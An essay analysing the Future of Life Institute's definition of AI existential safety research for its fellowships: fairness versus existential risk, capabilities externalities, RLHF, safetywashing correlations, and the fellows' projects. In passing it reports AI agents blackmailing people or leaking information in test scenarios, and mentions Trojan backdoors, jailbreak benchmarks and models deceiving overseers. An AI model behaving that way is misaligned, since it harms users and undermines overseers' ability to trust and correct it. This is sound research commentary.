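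Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as shown when an outbreak of COVID-19 in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Her case is weakest on permanence, which is what makes a catastrophe existential. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the world did recover from COVID-19.

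Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out resistance. People protest, organise and change their minds about a technology, any of which might slow or reverse society's slide towards disaster.

Jedlička overstates this slightly, since Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and mentions citizens resisting surveillance. But in her account their resistance leads only to more surveillance, so his complaint about the emphasis is fair. It is less clear that resistance would make the world safer, since Jedlička himself expects that fear of advanced AI could provoke major social conflict before the technology arrives.

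FLI's definition doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be sudden, so Kasirzadeh's argument is compatible with it even if she is right. A student could study the accumulative route as analytic research if she argued that it was among the most probable routes. She would need more than Kasirzadeh's claim that there is no inherent reason to consider it less plausible than the decisive route, since both might be very unlikely.

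The argument does show that one can't classify a harm in isolation. Racial bias in a single court is not an existential threat, but it could be part of one. The plan condition allows for this, since an applicant could base her plan on how such harms accumulate.

This argument is too easy to make. Almost any social harm erodes trust a little, so if FLI accepted a loose version of the argument, it would have to admit nearly everything, and its definition would become as vague as the term "AI safety". Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications, but she leaves open how to tell when accumulated harms are approaching a dangerous threshold. Until someone works that out, an applicant would have to argue that the harm she studies is unusually important, perhaps because a whole country's courts depend on the same model, since correcting the software in one county would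 barely reduce the overall risk.

Some work on accumulating harms does not describe a route to extinction. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative AI risks" to mean risks that develop through repeated everyday use of AI, and proposes that they deserve sustained attention just as existential risks do. Research on these risks for their own sake might be very worthwhile, but like fairness research, it would still need a plan to count under the definition.

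### Critch's case for fairness and accountability

Critch is a more awkward critic for FLI because he helped establish the term "existential safety" and thought much ordinary work on fairness already contributed to that goal. In his November 2020 post, he gave these scores out of ten to three fields that deal largely with present-day problems. "Neglect" is the gap between a field's technical progress and what he thought was needed, and the 2030 figures are his forecasts.

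| Field | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Fairness did well partly because it forces computer scientists to think about society as a whole. They have to turn a value that people disagree about into something a machine can follow. In a paper that Critch recommends, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan prove that three reasonable standards of fairness for risk scores, such as those for recidivism, cannot all hold at once except in special cases.

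A simplified example with two groups of 1,000 defendants shows how such a conflict arises. In group A, 500 will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will. The software flags 400 people in group A as dangerous, of whom 300 reoffend, and 160 people in group B, of whom 120 reoffend. In one sense it treats the groups alike, since in both groups 75% of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who reoffend.

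But among the people who would *not* have reoffended, the software wrongly flags 100 out of 500 (20%) in group A and 40 out of 800 (5%) in group B, so those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, better engineering cannot make all three measures equal. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters most. Critch hoped that researchers who had struggled with questions like this would be better at society-wide safety problems.

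He also saw a direct connection between fairness and existential risk, because it is unfair to endanger all of humanity without giving everyone a say. He hoped that concern for fairness would make people less willing to accept the premature release of systems that concentrate power in a few hands. Fairness research can also show governments that a demand on AI companies is technically feasible, which he considered the main way computer scientists could help.

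He scored accountability higher because he thought technology companies were far too free to do as they liked in private. He compared them with drug companies. Most companies may not develop synthetic viruses, and those with permission must follow standard safety procedures and let outsiders audit them. He wrote that in 2020 almost no similar rules applied to companies developing dangerous algorithms in their own laboratories. He hoped that researchers who worried about unaccountable AI products would start to worry about unaccountable AI companies.

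Critch gave research on robustness to changed conditions one out of ten, although it sounds much closer to what FLI wants because it studies systems that keep working in situations absent from their training. Companies need robust systems before they can sell them, so he expected progress to bring products to market sooner instead of making them safer once they arrived. He also thought researchers in the field seldom reflected on society and so were collectively blind to the consequences of what they were helping to build. One paper he liked, on robust human organisations, had only eight citations.

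FLI's two examples fall in areas with very different scores. Recidivism software belongs to fairness, which scored six, while stopping cars from crashing is largely a matter of robustness, which scored one. But he also recommended a 2017 paper on autonomous cars that plan around their effect on human drivers, and listed it under human-robot interaction, which scored six. The same broad topic can look useful or nearly useless depending on which part a researcher studies, which supports FLI's decision not to reject a project on its topic alone.

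The scores are harder to reconcile with FLI's plan condition. Critch did not assume that people would use the results only for existential safety, so his score of six for fairness research applies to ordinary contributions made without a plan. If he was right, FLI's condition excludes some research that would reduce existential risk.

The benefits Critch described are rather indirect, though. They depend on changing how computer scientists think and what governments believe they can demand, and one more thesis may do little to change either. Governments can also regulate AI companies without waiting for advances in fairness research. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had given essentially no weight to other researchers' judgement.

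He wanted existential safety to get attention of its own, so he was not asking FLI to abandon the distinction. He also noted that most fairness research "has not been done with existential safety in mind", and that research using fairness for society-wide safety was quite neglected. A funder that asks fairness researchers for a plan encourages them to do this neglected research, and an applicant could base her plan on his arguments.

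### The objection to asking for a plan

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to the kind of test the plan condition sets. They argue that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By this standard, research on bias, privacy and extinction belongs to one field. But the standard might exclude research on whether a government may legitimately use AI to make decisions, since that question isn't naturally one about harm.

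Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that their argument applies to any attempt to create a separate discipline for existential risks from advanced AI, "regardless of what label it gives this discipline", so FLI can't avoid it by calling its subject "existential safety". One of their reasons is that the technical work overlaps so much. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training text contained such things. Putting the two problems in different fields hides what they have in common.

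Their criticism of plans is that they rely on an extra premise. A researcher who presents an experiment on today's systems as protection against a future catastrophe has to assume that future systems will be similar enough for the lessons to carry over. That assumption may or may not be true, but it isn't part of the experiment. Two papers could report similar experiments, and only one might mention future systems. The researchers who mention them will tend to be those who already believe that catastrophic risk is what matters. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this "gatekeeping" and expect it to make the field worse at reducing harm.

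This accurately describes FLI's condition. The student with the recidivism model could do the same work in her first year whether or not she had a plan for language models, but it would count only if she had the plan.

But a fellowship funds a person for several years, and her plan affects what she does next. If she wants to catch deceptive AI, she will move from court software to language models as soon as she can, whereas if she wants fairer courts, she may study how judges use the scores. A funder about to pay for five years of her work has good reason to ask which she wants. The objection would be much stronger against a prize for finished papers, because the experiments could already be evaluated.

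The condition remains somewhat unfair. A talented student who doubts the whole idea of existential risk gets no funding, even if they would have run the same experiments throughout, while a less talented student who has read about the subject knows what to write. FLI can reduce this problem by reading proposals carefully, but any funder that asks applicants about their purposes will have it to some extent.

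Harding and Kirk-Giannini advise AI safety funders to be open to research that doesn't explicitly claim to reduce catastrophic or existential risk. They anticipate the worry that this would take resources from preventing the worst disasters. They reply that funders should judge every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. Work on catastrophes will still get priority if it does better by that measure, though they suspect it won't do better.

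This is their real disagreement with FLI, and resolving it depends on numbers that nobody has. If a thesis had one chance in a million of preventing the extinction of the roughly eight billion people now alive, it would save 8,000 of them on average, before counting anyone not yet born. Few fairness projects could do as much good. If the chance were one in ten billion, the thesis would save less than one life on average, and the fairness project would probably be the better choice. Funders currently have no experiment that would show which figure is closer to the truth. Judging each project on its merits would therefore mostly reproduce what the judges already believed about extinction, though the principle is sensible.

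### Why a funder might keep the line narrow

FLI's condition is much like one a cancer charity might apply to research on heart disease. The charity doesn't usually fund such research, and people don't take this to mean that heart disease is unimportant. FLI's added sentence about valuable work is a politer way of making that point. The charity might well fund a heart researcher who could explain how her work might help treat cancer, and asking her to explain would seem reasonable. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the harms of AI are more closely related than cancer and heart disease, and often share causes and remedies. Where that is true, researchers should find it easy to write the plan FLI asks for.

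The most practical reason for a narrow definition is limited funding. Each student FLI supported to work on self-driving cars would mean one fewer working on extinction. Car makers already have strong reasons to prevent crashes, since crashes hurt sales. Critch similarly said that robustness in general had never been particularly neglected, because the commercial incentives for it are so strong. Courts don't face the same commercial pressure, but he thought fairness had attracted so much excitement by 2020 that it was no longer particularly neglected either.

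The counts in *AI Safety for Everyone* also support FLI's case, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh published them to argue for a broader view. If papers on existential risk are a small part of the rarest category in the peer-reviewed literature, a funder who cares about that risk can reasonably conclude that academics are neglecting it. The counts exclude preprints and forum posts, which weakens this conclusion somewhat, but the fellowships are for people at universities, where peer-reviewed papers matter a great deal.

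Critics in the press often complain more broadly that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed this as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on the future too. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from real harms today.

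Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the claim about hype and investment. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Even if fear had brought in more money, some of that money could have gone to present-day problems. On the second effect, they pointed out that many academics and campaigners had signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk alongside the executives.

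Risto Uuk, the second author, works for FLI, which has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The reasoning still holds up fairly well, though a lack of evidence that people were distracted doesn't show that they weren't.

The question is simpler for the fellowships because FLI set that money aside for reducing existential risk. Turning away a student who works on fairness therefore takes no money meant for fairness research. One charity can specialise like this and leave other problems to other funders. But if most funders of AI safety did the same, few would be left to support such students, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's objection would be much harder to answer.

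## Research that makes AI systems more capable

The Future of Life Institute's other exclusion is "increasing the general competence of AI systems". The institute gives two examples. The first is better generative modelling, which means building systems that produce new text, images or sound resembling the material they were trained on. The second is creating agents that can optimise objectives in partially observable environments, where an agent has to act without access to all the relevant information. A poker program, for example, has no access to the other players' cards.

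Together, the two examples describe the AI agents that companies now sell fairly well. A language model is a generative model, and developers set it to pursue goals on computers and networks that it can only partly observe. FLI was therefore declining to fund much of the work that leads to the systems it worries about.

Others already fund research that makes AI systems more capable, as they do research on avoiding car crashes. Critch gave research on training many AI agents to interact two out of ten for its helpfulness to existential safety. He expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, and forecast that by 2030 it would not be neglected at all. But work on general competence may also do harm, which is hard to say of crash avoidance. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that a more intelligent system can more easily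 avoid mistakes, but also more easily destroy things or serve a malicious person. A quick-witted and knowledgeable agent need not be honest or kind. A fellowship for capabilities research might therefore bring existential danger closer.

### Training from human feedback

The exclusion is hard to apply because one method can make a system both safer and more capable. Training from human feedback is the best-known example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses the problem that nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg. With a crude formula, the robot may earn the reward without doing what anyone wanted.

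"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trains an agent using people's choices between pairs of video clips. A person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to score each moment so that the clips people prefer get higher totals. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the network's predicted probability that a person will prefer the first clip is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The agent trains to maximise the predicted score while people continue to judge new clips. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

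Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for the work. Communicating what people actually want to an AI system would help address the concern that its objectives might conflict with human values. It would also let this kind of training handle many more tasks, since most useful tasks have no ready-made score. A footnote explained how to adapt the method to partially observable environments. A reviewer applying FLI's definition could have classified the paper as research on safe objectives or on general competence, and cited passages from it to support either choice.

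Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. People preferred the answers of a retrained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. Retraining the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. This made the method attractive to companies, and it became a standard way of turning a raw language model into a product.

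The retraining made the model safer in some respects. On tasks where the answer should stick to a given text, the retrained model made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But when told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it had become better at following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that in most cases it would follow an instruction even if that could cause harm.

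Whether the method increased "general competence" depends on what FLI means by the phrase, which it did not define. On several public tests the retrained model at first did slightly worse than GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues had to mix in some of the original kind of training to recover most of the loss. By that measure, competence hardly changed. But ordinary people could do far more with the model than before, which is surely closer to what a worried funder cares about. It is harder to say how much safety researchers sped up this change, since companies had every reason to look for a similar method.

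### A more explicit test

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed comparing a method's effect on safety with its effect on capabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to improve a model's ability to flag unusual inputs. One method might improve this ability without changing the model's general accuracy, while another might improve both. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the extra accuracy a "capabilities externality" and advise her to avoid it. They also advise her to measure both effects and show that safety improved more than it would have through ordinary progress.

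They also wrote the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their own paper improves safety more than capabilities, and how it might hasten the arrival of existential risks. One tick-box is for work that advances common capabilities goals, including generation, sequential decision making, helpfulness and following clear instructions. Both of FLI's examples would qualify, as would the work of Ouyang and colleagues.

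The obvious weakness is that researchers assess their own work. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sample sheet for *Jiminy Cricket*, their project on moral behaviour in text games. They noted that they had also made a popular software library faster, but left the box empty because other tools offered similar speed-ups. That may well be right, but almost anyone in a crowded field could say the same.

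Hendrycks applied the test to whole research areas in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts he co-wrote. The series favours research on honesty over research on truthfulness, because a truthful model has to be accurate, which the rest of the field is already working on, while an honest model only has to assert what it believes. Research on making systems averse to gaining power passes most easily, since it restricts what they can do. The series then raises the question of who would want such a system, since a military, for example, would not.

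Ouyang and colleagues argued that developers may not adopt a safety technique that makes their systems perform worse. This is a difficulty for the test, because the research that most clearly avoids helping capabilities may be the research that companies are least likely to use. Hendrycks and Mazeika's best candidates are methods that leave capabilities unchanged, so companies at least have no reason to refuse them.

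### Measuring the overlap

Two years later, Hendrycks and a larger group tested how distinct common measures of safety are from capabilities. Their paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), is named after their term for misrepresenting capability gains as safety progress. They collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models (which have not had the extra training that makes a chatbot) on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then gave each model a single capabilities score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. The capabilities score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

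Next they checked whether about two dozen safety measures put the models in the same order. A correlation of 100% means exactly the same order, zero means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. As a yardstick, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. These are some of the results for chat models, with every score arranged so that higher means safer:

| Measure | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
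|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resists prompts that another AI wrote to defeat its safeguards | −42.8% |
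| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capabilities. MT-Bench measures something close to what Ouyang and colleagues were trying to improve, and a company can raise its score by training a bigger model. Most of the bias measures had low correlations with capabilities. The fairness research that FLI excludes therefore appears to carry little risk of making AI systems more capable, unlike much of what people call alignment research.

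How closely a model's measured calibration tracks its accuracy can depend on the metric. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is 50% confident in its answers to yes-or-no questions and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 99% confident and gets 99% right. But the Brier score, a popular metric that averages the squared gap between stated probability and outcome, is 0.25 for the first model and about 0.01 for the second (lower is better). The score therefore depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a metric of calibration error alone.

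Ren and colleagues also reported that verbal arguments poorly predicted how safety test scores relate to capabilities. People can argue convincingly either that robustness to attack is just another capability or that it is a separate property. Scores on older tests with tricky wording mostly rose with capabilities, while scores on newer tests of defeating safeguards fell. This makes fellowship applications harder to review, because a proposal consists largely of verbal arguments. Ren and colleagues listed grant-seeking among the causes of safetywashing.

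Still, a high correlation shows that more capable models tend to score better, not that raising one model's score makes it more capable. Ren and colleagues knew that researchers could hold the model fixed, but thought they would stop doing so once a benchmark became popular. The correlations are better evidence that funding work on a problem would be wasteful, because the problem may go away as models improve, than that the work is dangerous.

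### What the newer studies add

Research in 2026 has made the correlations look much less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. Scores correlated with a general knowledge test at 0.71 when safe and unsafe records were given equal weight, but at only 0.16 when the score counted only how often models recognised the safe records. The second correlation had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models.

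A cruder problem with R-Judge's usual headline score is that answering "unsafe" every time earns 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

Capability was not consistently related to safe behaviour either. More knowledgeable models were better at completing ordinary customer-service tasks, but in the first 21 models they were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with safety). With 40 models the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty is too wide to tell whether it really changed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack, or misbehave more on their own.

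A more capable model can correctly receive a worse safety score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which might produce harmful weapon designs that the much older GPT-2 could not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, found that training aimed specifically at safety reduced their vulnerability substantially more than general progress would predict. Both papers support FLI's exclusion, since they suggest that capability doesn't reliably bring safety and that people can work on safety directly.

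The findings of Wang and colleagues create more problems for any attempt to define the exclusion numerically. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose correlation with capabilities, calculated using Ren and colleagues' method, is below a set threshold. But the same project could pass or fail depending on the metric and the models used. A student applying for a fellowship also has no results to measure yet.

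*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) more modestly recommends that papers on technical alignment include a short assessment of whether the technique would help irresponsible or malicious people. An applicant could write one before doing any experiments. Such an assessment would have been useful for human feedback, where the toxic answers came from the obedience that the training was meant to produce.

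### Whether safety research needs capable systems

Some researchers reply that they have to advance capabilities because the most serious safety problems appear only in advanced systems. This argument has some merit. Ouyang and colleagues valued working on real models because it showed them which techniques worked, though they admitted they were not directly facing the problems of superhuman AI.

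Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that many neglected safety problems can be worked on without new capabilities, and that safety researchers can leave building better systems to the rest of the field and then study the results. This seems right for a PhD student, who can examine a language model for signs of deception without making it more capable.

The answer works less well for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Any method that gets reliable answers from such a system is likely to make it more useful too. Ren and colleagues found that both benchmarks they examined from this field were essentially capability tests, and they regard much of the field's work as capabilities research under another name. But people still need ways to supervise these systems, even if the benchmarks are poor.

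A more ambitious version of the reply is that better AI will itself do safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before a more powerful one replaces it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that automation could speed up both safety and capabilities research, but that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Faster progress would help only if safety research gained more from it than capabilities research did, and neither paper gives much reason to expect that.

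### What a reviewer can tell from a proposal

A reviewer can apply the exclusion fairly confidently when a proposal's main aim is to make AI generally more capable. A plan to generate sharper images is excluded unless it comes with a plan for reducing existential risk, but a plan to limit how much power an agent acquires qualifies. The X-Risk Sheet helps reviewers assess proposals because its questions about goals can be answered before there are any results.

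For the many proposals in between, a reviewer can look up whether the applicant's chosen benchmark tracks capabilities, and ask her to report a measure of general ability alongside her safety results. Neither step would show how large the side effects will be. In 2017 a careful reader could see that learning from human preferences would make AI more widely useful, because Christiano and colleagues said so in their introduction, but nobody could have predicted from the proposal that the method would help a language model's users more than making the model a hundred times larger.

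Such surprises are rare, and one student adds very little to what companies are already doing. If FLI admits a borderline capabilities project by mistake, it will most likely just waste a stipend. Rejecting every project that might make a system more useful would be worse, because it would exclude much of the safety research that developers are likely to adopt.

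## Who won the fellowships and what they worked on

In October 2026, FLI listed 21 Buterin fellows on its website, 17 of them PhD students and four postdoctoral researchers. Their research mostly fits the definition, though whether several fellows' work fits depends on its purpose, which their short public profiles leave out.

### From the application to the award

An applicant for a PhD fellowship sends FLI a CV, the names of up to three referees and a research statement of at most three pages. According to Granted AI's *FLI AI Safety Grants*, a database entry that reproduces the autumn 2025 call, the statement should explain why the applicant is interested in AI existential safety, give a technical specification of the research, and explain why the research would reduce existential risk. The student with the recidivism model would have perhaps a page in that last part to explain how she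 plans to get from court software to advanced AI. Students already in a PhD programme must also explain why their existing funding doesn't allow such work. The referees send letters and answer a brief questionnaire about the applicant.

After a first round of deliberation, FLI draws up a short list and holds interviews. Applicants who met the November 2025 deadline could expect offers by the end of March. FLI refunds short-listed applicants' application fees for up to five PhD programmes, even if they don't win a fellowship. In the 2023 round, according to mmfli, FLI also invited them to a session on research groups that would be good places to do existential safety research, which gave FLI some influence over where people applied.

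In the first round, an external panel of 25 academics considered almost 100 applications and chose eight PhD fellows and one postdoc, according to Jones (2022) in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*. Five of the eight students also won fellowships from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, which split the cost equally with FLI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022), its programme looked for academic excellence, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI, and gave its fellows "a broad mandate" to work out which research was most valuable. These criteria were looser than FLI's, and the overlap in winners suggests that the exact wording of FLI's definition may not have decided many cases.

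FLI hasn't published its scoring rules, its reviewers' comments, or the successful and rejected proposals, so an outsider can't tell whether the panel ever turned down an excellent proposal because it was about preventing car crashes.

Successful applicants still need a professor's support. *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, a forum post by people taking part in the programme, quotes FLI's rules. All of a student's advisers must confirm that they will support the student's work on AI existential safety. First-year students who are still rotating between professors need only an "existence proof", meaning one professor who would support this work. If a student changes adviser, the new one must also confirm or the fellowship ends. A postdoc's mentor must provide office space and ensure that the local research community welcomes the postdoc.

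After that, FLI asks PhD fellows for a progress report of about one page each year. That is light supervision for a five-year award, so in practice the adviser is the one who sees whether a fellow is still working on existential safety.

### The fellows and their universities

The table groups FLI's fellows by university and by class, the year FLI gives for each award.

| University | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
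|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Erik Jenner, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan, Johannes Treutlein, Nisan Stiennon (postdoc) | Kayo Yin | | Samyak Jain | |
| Oxford | | | Angira Sharma, Nandi Schoots (postdoc) | | Yawen Duan, Lisa Thiergart |
| Stanford | | | Luke Bailey | Jared Moore | |
| MIT | Stephen Casper | Peter S. Park (postdoc) | | | |
| Cambridge | Usman Anwar | | | | |
| Carnegie Mellon | | Caspar Oesterheld | | | |
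| ETH Zurich | Xin Cynthia Chen | | | | |
| Harvard | | | Ekdeep Singh Lubana (postdoc) | | |
| Max Planck Institute | Zhijing Jin | | | | |
| Washington | | | | | Joie Zhang |

Two entries differ from FLI's list. FLI now lists Jin at Toronto, where she is an assistant professor, but she won the fellowship as a student at the Max Planck Institute in Germany. FLI gives no university for Lubana, whose profile lists Harvard. FLI's list also changes over time, so its classes are not a perfectly reliable record of who won in which year. In August 2026 it included only 15 PhD fellows and had Duan at Cambridge in the class of 2023.

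Seven of the 21 fellows were at Berkeley, and 15 were at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford or MIT. Although FLI set no geographic limits, every fellow was at a university or institute in the United States, Britain, Switzerland or Germany. A reviewer of PhD applications remarked in *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute AI existential* that most came from a handful of universities. The adviser rule probably adds to this concentration, because professors willing to sign are easier to find where a group already works on the subject.

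Some of the fellows also share advisers. FLI's profile *Alexander Pan* lists Jacob Steinhardt as Pan's adviser, and Steinhardt also advises Yin. David Krueger, the co-author of ARCHES, advised both Anwar and Lubana. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, ran the MIT laboratory where Park worked. FLI doesn't explain on its fellowship pages how it handled that connection. The shared advisers mean that a few professors' views of existential safety shaped a good part of the programme, though sharing an adviser isn't evidence of favouritism in such a small field.

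### How securely eight of them fit

Jenner's research fits the definition most easily. In its profile *Erik Jenner*, FLI describes research on "principled techniques for aligning even very powerful AI systems with human values". His earlier work on interpreting reward models, the scoring networks used in training from human feedback, falls under FLI's example about objectives. The research described in the profile also meets the requirement that the work could bring the risk to extremely low levels, since it covers the "very powerful" systems that might cause a catastrophe. The profile predates his start at Berkeley, so it is evidence of what he planned to do.

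Casper's work on interpretability fits two of FLI's examples. Filan (2023) interviewed him about a benchmark he had helped develop, which tests whether interpretability tools can find "Trojan horses" in neural networks. A Trojan is a deliberately planted fault that changes a network's behavior only when the input contains a particular trigger. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can check whether a tool finds it. A network with a Trojan also resembles the case FLI worries about, a system that passes every ordinary test but misbehaves in a situation nobody tested. However, a planted fault may be easier to find than one a system acquired by itself.

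Bailey's research fits FLI's definition less clearly. In its profile *Luke Bailey*, FLI says he wants to make AI models more robust by developing new training algorithms and a better theory of how models fail. The profile doesn't mention catastrophes, and none of FLI's technical examples mentions robustness. FLI's reviewers evidently valued robustness research more highly than Critch did, since Jones uses the word "robust" or "robustness" in describing the research of four of the first eight PhD fellows.

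Part of the explanation is that "robustness" covers different problems. Treutlein, one of those four, studied the robustness of *objectives*. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in a town where every customer has a red door. In another town, the robot might get stuck on an unfamiliar kerb, or it might travel efficiently to the nearest red door because that is the goal it learned. The second failure is more worrying in a powerful system, since the system keeps all its abilities and uses them for the wrong goal. FLI's example about objectives clearly covers this failure. Bailey's profile doesn't indicate which kind of robustness he means. If he wants models to withstand attackers, his research could fall under the cybersecurity example, but a reader has to supply that argument.

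Oesterheld works on formalisms. According to FLI's profile *Caspar Oesterheld*, he studies how to keep future interactions safe between AI agents with conflicting objectives. Underline's *Caspar Oesterheld* lists a talk by him on "simulation-based program equilibria", an idea that begins with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

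Unlike a person, a computer program can run a copy of its opponent before it decides whether to cooperate. Suppose each of two programs cooperates outright 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The simulated opponent may simulate the first program in turn, and so on, but each step has a 5% chance of ending the chain. The chain ends after 20 steps on average, always with cooperation, which every program in it then copies. Two such programs therefore always cooperate with each other, but against a program that always betrays, each would betray 95% of the time.

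This work counts only if it meets FLI's qualifier that a formalism must help predict or mitigate existential catastrophes. Oesterheld's adviser, Vincent Conitzer, makes the connection in FLI's profile of him. He expects AI systems to deal with one another directly, with little chance for people to mediate, and fears that the outcome could be far worse for everyone if each stubbornly pursues its own objectives. The work fits the definition well if one shares Critch's view that disaster is more likely to come from many interacting systems than from one misaligned system, and only loosely otherwise. A definition built on the word "alignment" might well have excluded Oesterheld.

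Caspar Oesterheld's later work fits FLI's definition less clearly. According to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*, he now works at Redwood Research on improving how models reason about questions whose answers nobody can verify, much of it in collaboration with Anthropic. Better reasoning might help AI do safety research, but it also increases general competence. FLI would presumably have asked for a plan if he had proposed this work as a student.

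Yin and Moore each do some research that fits FLI's definition and some that doesn't clearly fit. Yin works on the interpretability of language models and on language technology for signed languages. Interpretability research can count to the extent that it helps people predict dangerous behaviour. The work on signed languages is valuable to deaf people, but it makes AI systems more capable and has no obvious bearing on extinction. According to FLI's profile *Jared Moore*, Moore studies language models' tendencies toward deception and whether they can reason about what people think. Deceiving human overseers is one of FLI's own examples of risky behaviour. But in Stanford University's *Jared Moore*, he also mentions testing models in therapy, where the likely harm is to a patient. He also wants to improve models' social reasoning, and a model that understands people better could presumably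 deceive them better.

FLI has little reason to worry about this. It funds a student for five years, and few students spend five years on a single subject. FLI funds fellows on the condition that they are "working on AI existential safety research", but its published rules don't say how much of their time this should take, so a side project on signed languages doesn't break them.

Park is the only one of the eight whose work is mainly analytic. Park's biography at The Conversation, *Peter S. Park*, describes the central question as whether people who hand over their decisions to highly autonomous AI will come to regret "this potentially irreversible choice". Park investigates this with mathematics, social science and studies of current AI systems. A choice that people could never undo is the right kind of subject for the definition, but to meet FLI's wording strictly, Park would also have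 to argue that this is among the most probable routes to catastrophe.

Lubana's stated purpose fits the definition better than his papers appear to. FLI writes in its profile *Ekdeep Singh Lubana* that his doctoral work concerned ways the regulation of AI risk could fail, such as a model suddenly acquiring a new ability. He wants to use interpretability to monitor risks and to predict what AI agents will be able to do. The titles in ML Anthology's *Lubana, Ekdeep Singh* are more like basic science. One paper is about how a model abruptly learns to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, a table of numbers. There is a reasonable argument that this matters for safety, though someone who read only the papers might never think of it. If abilities can appear abruptly in training, a safety test done a week earlier might miss one.

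### The papers FLI lists as results

The Future of Life Institute lists 15 papers as results of its PhD fellowships. Casper contributed to three of them, including one on the open problems and fundamental limitations of training from human feedback, which he wrote with Chen, Anwar and others. That paper criticizes a popular safety method, so it clearly fits the definition's analytic clause. A fourth paper, by Duan and colleagues, surveys the whole field of alignment. The remaining 11 come from Jin's research group, the Jinesis AI Lab.

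Several of Jin's papers would easily qualify. Some cover the internal mechanisms of language models, or how further training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. *Cooperate or Collapse* is about whether a society of AI agents can cooperate sustainably, which is close to what worries Conitzer. But three others look more like FLI's example of racial bias in recidivism software. They cover whether language models lean towards democracy or authoritarianism, how content moderation differs between countries, and when models endorse limits on universal human rights.

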